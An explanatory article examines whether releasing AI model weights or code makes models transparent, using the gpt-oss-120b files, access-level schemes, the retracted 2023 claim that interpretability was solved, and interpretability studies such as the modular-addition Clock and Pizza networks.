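# Does publishing an AI model's code or weights make it transparent?

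## What is published when a model is called open

An AI model is software whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers set during training, and only in small part from instructions that programmers wrote. Some developers keep the whole model on their own servers and let customers send it requests. Others put the numbers on the internet for anyone to download, and people usually call these models "open" or "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the website where developers typically publish these models, hosted more than 200,000 of them for generating text by mid-2025.

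The transparency claim, made by companies and campaigners and written into some laws, is that a model is transparent, or that outsiders can audit it, if its code or weights are public. The expectation behind it comes from ordinary software. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, recounts that for decades, access to the source code settled whether a program counted as open. Anyone with the source code could inspect and change the program, while a customer with only the compiled version could do little more than run it. An AI model has more parts than a conventional program, and "open" may refer to any of them.

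### The parts of a model

The architecture is the plan of the calculation: which arithmetic steps the model performs, in what order and on how many numbers at a time. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that fill in the plan. Many of the steps have the same simple form. A layer receives a list of numbers *x* and computes

*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

where *W* is a grid of weights, *b* is a further list of weights and *f* is a fixed function, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. Take a tiny layer with two inputs, one output, the weights 0.5 and −0.3, and *b* set to zero. For the inputs 2 and 1 it gives 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. For the inputs 1 and 4 the sum is −0.7, which *f* turns into 0. The weights are the same both times. The results differ, and results of this sort are the model's activations: the intermediate numbers it computes while it processes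 a particular input. A file of weights contains no activations. To get them, someone has to run the model on an input and record what happens inside.

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers, which produce a probability for every token that could come next. A short program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The architecture and weights together determine these probabilities for any input, so a person who has both can run the model without the developer's help. The architecture alone is not enough, and Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out that even the complete published source code does not fully define or predict how a system behaves.

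Training sets the weights. They usually begin as random numbers. The training code then feeds the model passages from the training data, measures how badly it predicted the next token (the loss, *L*), and shifts each weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* is a small step size. The code repeats this an enormous number of times. Further rounds of training, with other data and other measures of success, turn the predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. Nobody picks the value of an individual weight at any stage. Developers save copies of the weights as training goes on, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. A typical release contains only the final weights, so outsiders cannot follow how the model came to be what it is.

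### One release, file by file

In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two models with downloadable weights, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger is gpt-oss-120b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In October 2025 the Hugging Face repository of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* held these files at its top level, apart from one small housekeeping file:

| Files | Size | What they contain |
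|---|---|---|
| 15 weight files | about 65.3 GB together | The parameters |
| Index to the weight files | 54.5 kB | Which parameters are in which file |
| Tokenizer and two small companion files | 27.9 MB | The vocabulary of tokens and the rules for cutting up text |
| Configuration | 2.09 kB | Settings of the architecture, such as the number and size of the layers |
| Generation settings | 177 bytes | Defaults for producing text, including the tokens that end an output |
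| Chat template | 16.7 kB | The layout that turns a conversation into input for the model |
| README | 7.11 kB | A description of the model for users |
| Licence and usage policy | 11.4 kB and 201 bytes | Terms of use |

Two more folders bring the repository to 196 GB. One contains OpenAI's seven files of weights in their original format and a 377-byte configuration file.

OpenAI's page for developers lists the model at 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active. The figures differ because the model uses a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120b*, a technical profile that draws on OpenAI's documentation, gives a more exact count of 116.83 billion and adds that the expert blocks, which hold over 90% of the parameters, use 4.25 bits per parameter. This fits the file sizes. Spread over 116.83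 billion parameters, 65.3 GB comes to about 4.5 bits each, slightly above 4.25 because parameters outside the expert blocks take up more bits.

The top level of the repository contains no Python files, so it lacks the model code, the program that carries out the architecture. Users get this code from general software libraries such as Transformers and vLLM. For a model of this type, it is usually hundreds of lines long. It uses much larger libraries for the arithmetic and takes the model's particular sizes from the configuration file. The top level also has no training code, training data or earlier checkpoints.

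A person can read the licence, README, chat template and settings from start to finish, since together they come to roughly 40 kB, about the length of a magazine article. Reading the weights aloud at one number per second would take about 3,700 years. The weights are about 31 million times the size of the configuration file that describes their arrangement.

Newer releases are larger but contain much the same components. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* page. DeepSeek's repository contains dozens of weight files of 13.9 GB each and a folder named "inference", the term for running a trained model.

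In its model card, OpenAI promises "complete access to the model's reasoning process", a phrase that could mislead a newcomer. It refers to the chain of thought, which is text that the model generates on the way to an answer. This text appears only when somebody runs the model, and it differs from the activations that produce it. Determining whether the text and the activations agree requires experiments, not just the published files.

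### From hosted service to fully open model

A release like gpt-oss-120b sits somewhere in the middle of a range. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research that over 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, set out seven levels of access:

| Level of access | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed, e.g. Flamingo (Google) | Nothing directly |
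| Hosted access, e.g. Midjourney v7 | Use the model through one particular application |
| API access, e.g. Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Send requests from other software |
| API access to fine-tuning, e.g. GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Also train the model further for specific needs, on the developer's terms |
| Open-weight, e.g. Llama 4 (Meta) and DeepSeek R1 | Download the weights and run the model independently |
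| Weights, data and code with use restrictions, e.g. BLOOM (BigScience) | Also obtain the training code and data, within the limits of a licence |
| Fully open | Obtain weights, code and data with no restriction on use |

People often describe the first four levels as closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data or code. A fully open model comes with the weights, training data and training code. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also includes the freedom to use, modify and share the model in its definition of "fully open". That freedom is a matter of licensing and doesn't affect what a reader of the files can see.

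Bengio and colleagues observe that most models described as "open source" are more accurately called open-weight. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence restricts use. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that "open" often overstates how transparent a release is, since nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without the training code and data. Several laws and standards bodies have their own definitions, which differ on what counts as open.

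Even "open-weight" has a looser and a stricter sense. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) apply the term only where the developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input and obtain its full list of probabilities. Weights alone would not qualify. They contrast open-weight models with hosted services, where a user types text and gets text back. A hosted service may include hidden instructions, content filters, a web search and more than one model, so the user cannot be sure which behaviour comes from the language model and which from the product built around it.

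A seven-level scale is convenient, but it suggests that openness is a single quantity, an idea that Nobel and colleagues reject. They divide an AI system into data, model artifacts, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure, and argue that each can be open to a different degree. A developer may publish the weights but withhold the data, or document a model thoroughly without letting anyone download it. This scheme is more useful for judging transparency than a single grade, which doesn't show whether a release includes the parts needed to answer a particular question. Someone who wants to know whether a particular book was in the training set needs the data, while someone who wants to measure how the model responds to a medical question only needs to run it.

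### Two meanings of "black box"

Critics of closed models often call them black boxes, meaning that the owner does not let outsiders look inside. People who study neural networks use the same phrase about models whose weights they have on their own disks, meaning that nobody, including the owner, can make sense of what is inside.

A model can be secret, hard to understand, or both. A lender's scoring formula with six terms may be a trade secret, but it would be easy to understand once published. All 117 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b are public, but it is hard to explain what they do together. A large model available only through a chat interface is both secret and hard to understand.

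Publishing a model's weights ends their secrecy but doesn't explain how the model works. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the public got the same weights its engineers already had. If seeing the weights were enough to understand a model, developers would already fully understand their closed models, and the only remaining problem would be getting them to share what they know.

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) is an early and much-cited statement of this point. It separates three sources of opacity in machine learning. First, companies and states deliberately keep some algorithms secret. Second, many people cannot read code, so even a published program is opaque to them. Third, machine-learning algorithms are opaque at the scale where they are useful, because mathematical optimisation over very many variables does not follow steps that match human reasoning. Burrell's examples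 were handwriting recognition and spam filtering, using models that are tiny by present standards. Disclosure, which means making a model or information about it public, addresses deliberate secrecy, and teaching people to read code or hiring an expert addresses the second source, but neither removes the opacity that comes from the optimisation itself.

In the technical literature, "black-box" and "white-box" can describe only how much access someone has to a model. Black-box access lets a researcher only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them read and change the weights and activations. A model can still be a black box to a researcher with full white-box access, in the sense that they don't understand how it produces its outputs.

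### The chain of inference

The claim that publishing a model makes it transparent leaves out intermediate steps. The full argument is that publishing a model lets outsiders inspect it, inspecting it lets them understand it, and understanding it lets them audit it. People stop at different points in this argument, so the transparency claim has a weak form (outsiders can inspect the model), a middle form (they can understand it) and a strong form (they can audit it).

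- The strong form is that the internals of an open model are understood: people know what it computes and why it gives the outputs it does.
- The middle form is that an open model is transparent, with nothing further about what "transparent" means.
- The weak form is that openness lets outsiders examine the model.

The strong form of the claim would establish a great deal if true, but it needs evidence about the current state of a science. The weak form is only that people have the opportunity to examine the model, so it can be true of a model that no one has ever examined. The middle form is the hardest to assess because "transparent" can mean visible or comprehensible. A speaker may mean the weak form and be able to defend it, while the audience understands the strong one.

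How much an outsider can inspect depends on which parts of the model the developer published and what equipment the outsider has. Running gpt-oss-120b takes a processor with about 80 GB of memory, which a university laboratory can afford and others can rent. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs much more memory. Inspectors cannot examine training data that the developer withheld, whatever equipment they have.

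Evidence that inspecting a model leads to understanding it has to come from interpretability, research aimed at explaining, in terms people can check, how a model turns inputs into outputs. For work on a model's internal mechanisms, Michaelov and colleagues judge a closed model insufficient and an open-weight model sufficient only "sometimes", because the researcher may also need the data or the training code. Their standard is whether a study can support a valid inference, which requires much less than a full account of the model. So even researchers who argue for open weights on scientific grounds treat them as a precondition for explaining a model, and don't claim that having the weights is enough to explain it.

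The last link, the audit, differs from the others because it does not always depend on understanding or publication. In an audit, someone other than the developer, or an internal team acting as an outsider would, examines a model against stated questions. Understanding how the model works would help, but some audits can do without it. A clinical trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure before anyone knows the mechanism, and an auditor can measure how often a model gives dangerous advice without knowing how the model produces it. The result holds for the cases tested and others sufficiently like them, which may not be enough to answer the question asked. Auditors also don't need the model to be published. Bengio and colleagues mention that a developer can give auditors full access before a model's release, and a company can do the same for a model that never leaves its servers. An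 open model may therefore be auditable in some respects even while its internals are poorly understood, and a closed model may be audited more closely than an open one that nobody has had the time or money to study.

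## Who has said that open models are transparent

Most well-known statements about open models make the weak or middle form of the claim. The main exception is from Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In late 2023 the firm told the US president, the US Senate and the UK Parliament that recent advances had solved the black-box problem. A signatory of the letter to the president and the partner who addressed the Senate later conceded that this was wrong.

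### What governments heard in 2023

In June 2023 Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, testified to the science committee of the US House of Representatives that open science and open-source AI prevent black-box systems and make companies more accountable. This is the middle form of the claim. His mention of accountability suggests that he was using "black box" to mean a secret system, and in that sense the claim is reasonable, because publishing a model ends its secrecy.

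In November 2023, Andreessen Horowitz published a letter to President Biden, who had just signed an executive order on AI that the firm feared would restrict open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the key sentence on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warning against superhuman AI. The firm described the black-box problem as the complaint about AI models that "the logic behind their conclusions is not transparent", and asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Since the firm had defined the issue as the logic behind a model's conclusions, "resolved" has to mean that people now know that logic, which is the strong form of the claim.

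The signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the economist Tyler Cowen. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, also signed, as did John Carmack, a programmer with his own AI start-up. About a dozen others joined them.

On 6 December 2023 Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim at one of the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings that the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organised. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". The sentence closes a paragraph on security, which argues that open source is safe because thousands or even millions of people "pore over each line" looking for flaws. That argument assumes that readers can recognise a flaw when they see it, so Casado needed to address the black-box objection, which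 is that readers cannot do this for an AI model.

Neither he nor the letter to Biden named any of the advances. The best-known interpretability result of that autumn came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2023, its researchers reported extracting understandable features from a small, one-layer language model. The result was promising, but the model was far simpler than any that companies were selling.

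Casado wrote that the advances ensured "the integrity of open source code models". That would not follow even if the problem had been solved, because a method for explaining how a model reaches its outputs would work just as well for a developer examining its own closed model. Such a method would let outsiders make good use of published weights, which is an argument for releasing them, but it would not show that anyone had examined a given open model or that the model had passed the examination.

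Casado used the other two forms elsewhere in the same statement. In a passage on large technology companies, he promised that open-source AI would keep the models Americans use "transparent, accountable, and adaptable". This is the middle form, and because he contrasted open-source AI with control by "an exclusive elite", his point was about who holds the models. In a passage on universities, he used the weak form, praising open source for giving scholars the freedom to analyse and adapt software. The point about universities gave senators no reason to accept the one about the black box, but Casado presented both as part of a single case for open source.

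The UK version went to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its inquiry into large language models. *If Anyone Builds It* places it after the letter to Biden and attributes the same "resolved" sentence to it. Much of the rest was also reused. Passages of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* follow Casado's statement nearly word for word, with "U.K." in place of "U.S.", and one passage still states that "America's AI leadership is crucial". The reuse makes it more likely that a mistaken sentence was copied from one document to the next without a specialist checking it, but it does not explain how the sentence got into the first document.

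### The objections and the concession

Researchers rejected the claim quickly. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal mechanisms of models, replied that almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false, and that it was outside "the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2024* (2024) that no AI researcher would support the claim, despite "some recent promising first steps". He concluded that the firm either did not understand the basics of a field it invests in or was committing perjury.

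Alexander's generalisation needs a qualification, because LeCun, one of the world's most prominent AI researchers, had signed the letter to Biden. But a signature on a long letter about open source is poor evidence that the signatory endorses every sentence in it. According to If Anyone Builds It, Carmack, for example, later said that he "hadn't proofread" the statement, that it was "clearly incorrect", and that he did not care much about the issue. The same article reports that Casado, when pressed, also acknowledged that the claim was untrue.

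Both concessions were informal. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no attempt by the firm or any signatory to contact the US or UK government to correct the record. They are not neutral, since the opacity of AI models is central to their case against building more powerful ones. But they also cite people with the opposite incentive who agree that these models are not understood. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". They also list the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having acknowledged the same gap in 2024 and 2025.

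Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Anthropic already has the weights, code and training data of every Claude model, so publishing them would not provide that understanding.

How far the 2023 claim was from the truth depends on the standard of understanding. *If Anyone Builds It* sets a very high standard, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. It says Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant, and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it. It guesses that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of that, and says the figure was not calculated. A more modest standard would require only reliable explanations of the outputs that matter to a user or a regulator.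 The 2023 claim did not meet this standard either. Casado wrote that the advances had solved the problem, with no limit to particular models or kinds of output, but the people developing the methods did not believe they had done so.

### The Lords committee and the American consultation

In its February 2024 report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted a "nuanced approach" to open and closed models. It asked the government to review the security implications quickly and to make sure that new rules "support rather than stifle competition". techUK, the British technology trade association, summarises the report's main recommendations in *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

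A government could follow this advice without deciding whether anyone understands the inside of an open model. The committee considered what could go wrong after a release and which firms would be able to compete. It also wanted competition to become an explicit aim of AI policy. This resembles a separate argument Casado had made in Washington, that heavy regulation would entrench a few large companies. That argument does not depend on the black-box claim, so it still stands after the claim's retraction.

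In the United States, Biden's executive order led to a consultation on the same choice. In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on powerful models with "widely available model weights". Supporters of open release thought restrictions were a real possibility. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), dated 25 March, cited remarks by Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce official, who had said his department was discussing large language models and that a team was "working on what's the answer". It also cited a magazine report that the department was considering a blockade on a broad category of general-purpose AI programs.

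They also cited a Harvard Business School paper on the economic value of open-source software. The paper is reasonable evidence that people gain a great deal from sharing software, but it has no bearing on whether they can understand a neural network, because software can be valuable to users who never look inside it.

The NTIA published its conclusions on 30 July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently, and it advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. In its summary, the agency said that open weights bring more people into AI research, reduce a few large developers' control of the market, and let users run models without sending their data to another company. None of these benefits requires anyone to understand how a model works. For example, a hospital that runs an open model on its own computers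 can keep its patients' records private even if no one can explain the model's answers. The agency could therefore decline to recommend restrictions without accepting the strong form of the transparency claim.

### Zuckerberg's essay

A week before the NTIA reported, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside the Llama 3.1 models. He distinguished deliberate harm done with AI from harm that nobody intended. On unintended harm, he argued that open-source AI should be much safer because the systems are "more transparent and can be widely scrutinized". He added that open-source software had historically been more secure for the same reason.

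Zuckerberg's phrase combines the middle form with the weak one. "More transparent" compares open models with closed ones, so it can be true even if both are mostly opaque. "Can be widely scrutinized" means only that many people are able to examine the models. Zuckerberg could say both without believing that people understand what happens inside Llama, and his defense of the release didn't depend on that belief.

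Zuckerberg's conclusion about safety holds only if people scrutinise the model, find the faults that matter, and correct them in the copies that people use. His evidence that this happens came from conventional software. Meta also withheld the training data and training code, so outsiders could scrutinise the finished Llama models much more thoroughly than the process that produced them.

### The open letter of July 2026

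The weak form has since gained much broader backing. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July 2026. The letter, which Nvidia published, urges American policymakers to support open-weight models.

The letter's timing had more to do with a dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, than with transparency. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reports that in the same week Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling one of Anthropic's models. The Treasury Secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions. Much of the letter therefore concerns competition, customers' control over their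 own data, and the difference between legitimate distillation and theft. The Next Web also points out that the signatories stand to gain if open AI spreads, because Nvidia sells chips to everyone and Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models.

The statements that bear on transparency are few, and their wording is careful:

| Wording | Form | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run" an open-weight model | Weak | The files are public and the person has suitable equipment |
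| Open models "increase transparency" | Middle, as a comparison | Outsiders can see more than they could of a closed model |
| Researchers and developers can "examine their behavior" | Weak | People can run the model and record what it does |
| Closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" | Weak, by implication | Outsiders would find some of these failures if they had the weights |

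The most important word is "behavior", which means what a model does when someone runs it. A researcher can study this without knowing anything about the calculation inside. The signatories list methods for studying what a model does, namely benchmarking, evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They don't mention interpretability or claim that anyone understands the internals of an open model. They write only that AI safety "may depend" on giving more people the ability to test and strengthen models.

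Testers can also study a closed model's behaviour by sending it requests, so the letter's argument depends on what the weights add, which is a good deal. Someone with a copy can run it as often as they like, without the developer's permission or the filters that a hosted service may place around it. The copy also stays the same between tests, whereas a company can change a hosted model.

The implied contrast about failures is weaker, because an open model can also fail in ways that outsiders don't detect if nobody tries the input that triggers the failure. Publication lets more people try that input, but how many do depends on how much interest the model attracts, which varies widely between models.

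The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They do not add that this limits the value of audits. An audit of the original files covers only those files, so a business that downloads a modified version from somewhere else may be running a model that no auditor has tested, even though its name suggests otherwise.

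More organisations soon signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft's copy has essentially the same text and more than 250 names, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which had been absent at the start. Anthropic is not on the list, but the interpretability company Goodfire is. Goodfire has good reason to want open weights, and it could sign this letter without claiming that interpretability is solved, which it could hardly have done with the 2023 letter. Andreessen Horowitz signed both letters, but the newer text had to suit 25 organisations, so it is weak evidence that the firm has changed its mind.

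### What critics and defenders disagree about

Amodei had stated the main objection a year earlier. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for the *Big Technology Podcast*, he said that openness works differently in AI than elsewhere, because people can see the source code of open-source software but "we can't see inside the model". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so he had a commercial reason to play down the benefits of open ones. But his objection does not depend on his motives, and it applies equally to Anthropic's own models.

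Taken literally, the remark goes too far, because anyone with the weights can read them and record the activations. It is accurate only if "seeing" includes understanding. A defender of open weights can accept the remark in that sense and still think the numbers are worth examining.

Other critics think that open-weight developers publish too little. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released its OLMo language model in February 2024 with the training data and training code. Hanna Hajishirzi, one of the project's leaders, argued at the time that researchers cannot scientifically understand how a model works without access to its training data. Michaelov and colleagues take a similar view of research on models' internal mechanisms.

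Developers can address this criticism by publishing the missing data and code, as Ai2 did. Researchers could then check whether a model had seen a test question during training, or trace a bias to the documents it came from. Amodei's criticism, that nobody can yet explain what billions of weights do together, applies even to a fully open model. The training data helps explain where a behaviour came from, but not how the finished model produces it.

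Defenders of open weights answer both criticisms by saying that outsiders can learn even less from a closed model. This is usually true for the general public, but for auditors it depends on what access the developer gives them, because a developer can give a chosen team full access to a model that it never releases. The public then has to trust the developer's choice of team and whatever the team is allowed to report, whereas a sceptic can repeat a test done on an open-weight model.

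Yudkowsky is an unlikely source, but he gives a good example of what defenders have in mind. In the article on If Anyone Builds It, he describes a demonstration from late 2024 by Transluce, an independent research laboratory. Its researchers worked on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta had published. They had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside the model, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. They then asked Llama which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, and it answered 9.11. Some of the strongest activations were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates in general and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

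Outsiders had found a plausible cause of an error and removed it, which they could not have done through a chat window, and Yudkowsky writes that he applauded. He adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that knowing roughly what millions of positions respond to is different from knowing everything about what one of them means.

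## What source code shows and what it leaves out

A five-line program is easy to repair because its rules are there on the page. Suppose a lender's program contains this line:

`if income < 20000: refuse`

Anyone who knows a little programming can find the rule and predict what will happen to an applicant who earns 19,000, without running the program. A critic who thinks the threshold is unfair can point to the line, and the lender can change it. Large programs are much harder to follow, and experienced programmers often misjudge what such a program will do. But a person wrote each line for a purpose, and a patient reader can usually work out what that line does.

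The code that runs a language model is readable, but it explains much less of the program's behavior than ordinary source code does. It sets out the arithmetic of the layers and contains nothing about medicine or the capital of France. The same code produces gibberish with random weights, answers to questions with the final weights, and insults if someone has retrained the model to be rude. The training code is just as readable, but a reader has to run it to find out what the trained model will do.

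### A network that learned to add

Modular addition is simple enough to show this in full. It means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. Clock arithmetic uses *p* = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one. In ordinary code, the whole rule for *p* = 113 is `(a + b) % 113`.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind chatbots, to do these sums. Its dimensions imply roughly 227,000 weights. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. The training code needs the correct answers, so a reader could tell what the task was, but the code did not contain the method the network would use.

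The network soon memorised the training pairs, getting every one right while failing on pairs it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The network had replaced a memorised table with a general method, but the code was the same throughout.

Nanda and colleagues recovered the method from the weights and activations. It has four steps:

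1. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network turns *a* into the pair cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*. It mainly uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It adds the two angles with the identities

   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

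3. It scores every possible answer *c* with

   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder.
4. It adds up the scores from the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For example, 100 + 20 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 113. If the five frequencies count equally, the answer 7 scores 1 on each, for a total of 5. The answer 8 scores 0.71 on frequency 14, so that frequency alone barely separates the two answers. On the other four, 8 scores −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2.

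The evidence for this account is strong. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores badly hurt performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with a simple formula did not change accuracy. The other 79 neurons fit less neatly, so the paper's claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm is more accurate for the network's general method than for its exact numbers. Although a programmer can write the same task in one line, reverse-engineering the network took a great deal of manual effort.

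### The same sums by a different method

Another network trained on the same task may use a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many networks to add modulo 59. They named Nanda's method the Clock and found a second method, the Pizza.

The main setting they changed concerns attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each token draws on the others. At an attention rate of 1 it works normally. At 0 it is the same for every input, and the rates in between mix the two. They ran three sets of experiments:

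| Layers | Width (length of the list of numbers for each token) | Attention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Random, from 0 to 1 |
| 1 | Random, from 32 to 512 | Random, from 0 to 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 128 | Random, from 0 to 1 |

The rest of the set-up stayed fixed. Every network trained on a random 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs for 20,000 passes, with the same optimiser, step size and penalty on large weights. Each had four attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism, and used the same function *f*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks in the first set therefore differed only in the attention rate and in the random elements of each run, such as the starting weights.

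A Pizza network also places *a* and *b* on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. For all pairs with the same remainder, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line that the midpoint is on. The scores for an answer *c* differ by one factor:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

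The extra factor shrinks towards zero when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Pizza networks compensate for this by using several circles. When the researchers restricted one such network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. When they isolated each of the three circles in turn, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

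Networks with low attention rates mostly became Pizzas and those with high rates became Clocks, probably because the Clock has to multiply the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*, which attention makes easy, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values. The boundary between them was sharp and moved as the networks got wider. Chance also played a part, since at a width of 1,024 with normal attention, the researchers got a Pizza only "after several tries" with the same settings.

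Zhong and colleagues discarded every network that didn't get 100% on the unseen pairs, so a tester who saw only the answers could not have told whether a network used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Someone who reads the code can now make a good guess from the width and the attention rate, but only because Zhong and colleagues trained the networks and looked inside them.

Even that guess applies to only a minority of the networks. Among those with one layer, 34% arranged their numbers in clean circles, and among those with four layers, 6% did. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left to analyze in detail later.

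*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies the various circuits. If that is right, Clock and Pizza differ in their details but implement the same algorithm, though researchers still had to work out that algorithm from trained networks.

Multiplication took longer to explain. Researchers studying networks trained to multiply modulo a prime found every frequency in use, which suggested a less intelligible method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had used the wrong mathematical tool. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one particular number, so multiplying means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Analysing the network in terms of these exponents made a few frequencies stand out, and the method looked like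 addition again.

### The code behind a Twitter feed

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its recommendations. Elon Musk had bought the company five months earlier. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reviewed the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and recognised a standard design. For each tweet, trained models estimate the probability that a user will like it, reply to it and so on. The program then computes

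score = Σ (coefficient × probability of the action)

and ranks the tweets by score. The company also calls the coefficients "weights", but its staff choose them, whereas training sets the weights of the models.

Twitter withheld the trained models and the data, which would have exposed users' private information. It also withheld most of the training code for models that detect rule-breaking tweets, because spammers could have exploited it. The code didn't include the coefficients, because staff adjust them often and store them separately, but Twitter published them in another file.

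Outsiders learned that tweets from paying subscribers had their scores multiplied by two to four. Signs that a user disliked a tweet counted heavily against it. The formula apparently didn't include how long people paused over a tweet, which Narayanan welcomed because people can't help staring at trash. In the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a researcher used the code to reject a rumour that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine. Published code is useful for this because it can show whether a programmer wrote such a rule, but it can't show whether the unpublished models had learned to rank those tweets lower.

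Users also couldn't learn from the code why Twitter had recommended a particular tweet to them, or which kinds of content the system amplified. Narayanan warned against assuming that even the subscriber boost meant two to four times the audience. Users react to what they see and the system responds to their reactions, so only experiments on the live service could measure the effect. The researcher at NYU pointed out that Twitter had meanwhile raised the price of the data needed for an outside audit to $500,000 a year.

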